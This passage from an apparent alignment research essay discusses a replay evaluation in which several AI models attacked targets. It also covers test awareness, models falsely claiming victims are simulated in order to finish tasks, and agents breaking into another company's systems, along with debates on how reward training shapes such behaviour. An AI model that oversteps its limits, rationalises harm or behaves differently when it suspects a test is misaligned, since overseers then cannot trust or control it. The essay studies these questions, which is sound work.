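| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

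A test that recorded only actions would treat GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 as equally safe, because neither tried to complete an attack. But their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attempt to fail, so a more capable model with the same priorities might go ahead. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm an attack would cause.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore come from stronger moral motives, better recognition of tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is even harder to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true in this evaluation. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation isn't a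 reliable excuse, since OpenAI has found similar reasoning in 0.76% of one sample of its own internal use.

### Whether rewards are the cause

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives an explanation that fits the replay. One way to align a model is to draw out the decent characters it learned from human text, as the persona selection model describes. He thinks the result is not robust to further training, because a model trained hard enough on very difficult objectives can learn to distort thoughts that seem aligned until they are compatible with reaching the goal. He writes that recent incidents involving another company's model were probably an example, but offers no experiment to support this.

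The mechanism is plausible because of how outcome rewards assign credit. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. In six attempts, it stops because the only way to finish would harm someone. In the other two, it generates the false claim that the person is simulated and finishes the task. If the reward measures only completion, GRPO reinforces everything in the two finished attempts, including the false claim, and makes the other six less probable. Training therefore strengthens bad reasoning whenever it leads to more finished tasks, even though the reward doesn't favour bad reasoning in itself. Developers can counter this by penalising harmful actions, provided that their grader detects them.

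Pachocki considers the second approach, rewarding good conduct during reinforcement learning, effective in the average case but brittle. In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds. They had either not learned the broader idea behind the rule or not applied it.

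Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training favoured reasoning that helped models to complete tasks, whether or not it was true. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect, because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. They tested only finished models, so the gap they found between judgement and action may not be drift. The concept of harm may never have had much influence on what models do during long tasks. Anthropic could test this by running the replay on copies of Mythos 5 saved at different points in its training. If reinforcement learning caused the problem, early copies should stop when they recognise that the target is real, and later copies should continue more and more often.

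### What more reward training might do

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks current language models are basically fine, mainly because they learned by imitating people. He expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning makes up more of training, and to disappear if a future kind of AI doesn't imitate people at all. He argues that any reward has errors and loopholes, and that continued training fits a system's desires ever more closely to the reward, including these flaws. If the reward depends on human approval, for example, a capable system might learn to get approval by threatening people.

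Developers could stop changing the system's desires before those desires fit the reward too well. Byrnes thinks this creates a different problem, because the system must then apply a fixed concept, such as "human flourishing", to situations nobody had in mind when it learned the concept. A person facing a strange new possibility can keep consulting their social instincts as they think about it, but an AI without those instincts would have only its learned concept to go on. The meaning of the concept could therefore drift even if the reward had not damaged it.

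Some readers objected that this underestimates current models. Claude can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using what it learned from human writing and later training. Human instincts are also a poor standard, since for most of history few people objected to slavery. One reader guessed that Claude Opus 4's moral judgements about the future would be closer to Byrnes's own, after a day's reflection, than those of most people. Byrnes replied that he might have been missing something. But these examples concern the judgements a model gives when asked, and Mythos 5 also gave good answers to direct questions.

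Defenders of the persona view can reply to Byrnes that a model uses the human concepts it already has when it learns from rewards. MacDiarmid's model cheated whether or not its instructions allowed it, but it became broadly malicious mainly when cheating broke the rules. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns from a reward, even when the reward has loopholes. Reinforcement learning has so far changed the features of small models very little, which also supports their view. If they are right, good and bad behaviours should keep changing in groups that people would recognise, however much reward training developers add. For example, a model that learns to cheat its users should also become less honest elsewhere, which would give developers some warning.

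The o3 results are a problem for this view because the model took misaligned actions without showing a bad character. Mythos 5's behaviour is also a problem, since its answers to questions often sounded like the ordinary Assistant's. A learned character might therefore persist in conversation while reward training determines how the model behaves during long tasks. Defenders could answer that an employee who talks himself into breaking the rules, or a student who thinks only about the examiner, is also a familiar human character. They may be right, but the view predicts little if any behaviour can be attributed to some character. To keep it testable, they would have to name the character in advance and show that its features, learned in pretraining, drive the behaviour.

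Carlsmith is less concerned about whether the motives are human. He thinks strange motives may well persist or increase in more powerful systems, but denies that this alone leads to disaster. The pessimistic argument is strongest for an enormously powerful system that pursues its own long-term goals, because a small flaw in those goals could ruin everything people care about. Carlsmith instead wants people to build systems that follow instructions and reject dangerous options, which he thinks leaves more room for error. Image classifiers similarly don't see as people do, since carefully altered pictures can fool them in ways that would never fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use.

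Carlsmith also points out that the misconduct researchers have observed mostly serves ends people can understand, such as finishing a task, and that good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should count as evidence too. Mythos 5 fits the first point, since it seems to have attacked in order to complete an exercise. But it also shows that good behaviour in such situations cannot be assumed. Carlsmith's approach depends on a model's willingness to reject harmful options, and that willingness failed while Mythos 5 was pursuing an ordinary goal. He acknowledges that alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will act in new situations. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to keep systems smarter than people from seeking power, and hopes developers would quickly stop doing so.

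Byrnes disagrees with Carlsmith more directly about what useful systems will want. He argues that an agent has to care about the state of the future to accomplish anything difficult, and that competition will favour agents that are determined and willing to bend rules. Carlsmith's best answer is that an agent can pursue a distant goal because someone has asked it to, and drop the goal when they tell it to stop. That answer depends largely on whether agents still defer in this way after training on longer and harder tasks. Mythos 5 gives both positions some support, because it nearly always obeyed an explicit prohibition but attacked anyway in three runs.

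Researchers could compare these predictions by giving copies of one model different amounts of reward training, then measuring what the copies judge to be harmful and what they do when they don't suspect a test. Byrnes would expect more rule-bending with more training, even in copies whose judgements remained good. If the persona view is right, judgements and actions will mostly change together, as they would in a single character. Carlsmith would care most about how reliably the copies reject dangerous options in unfamiliar situations, and he could accept increasingly strange internal motives as long as the copies kept doing so reliably.
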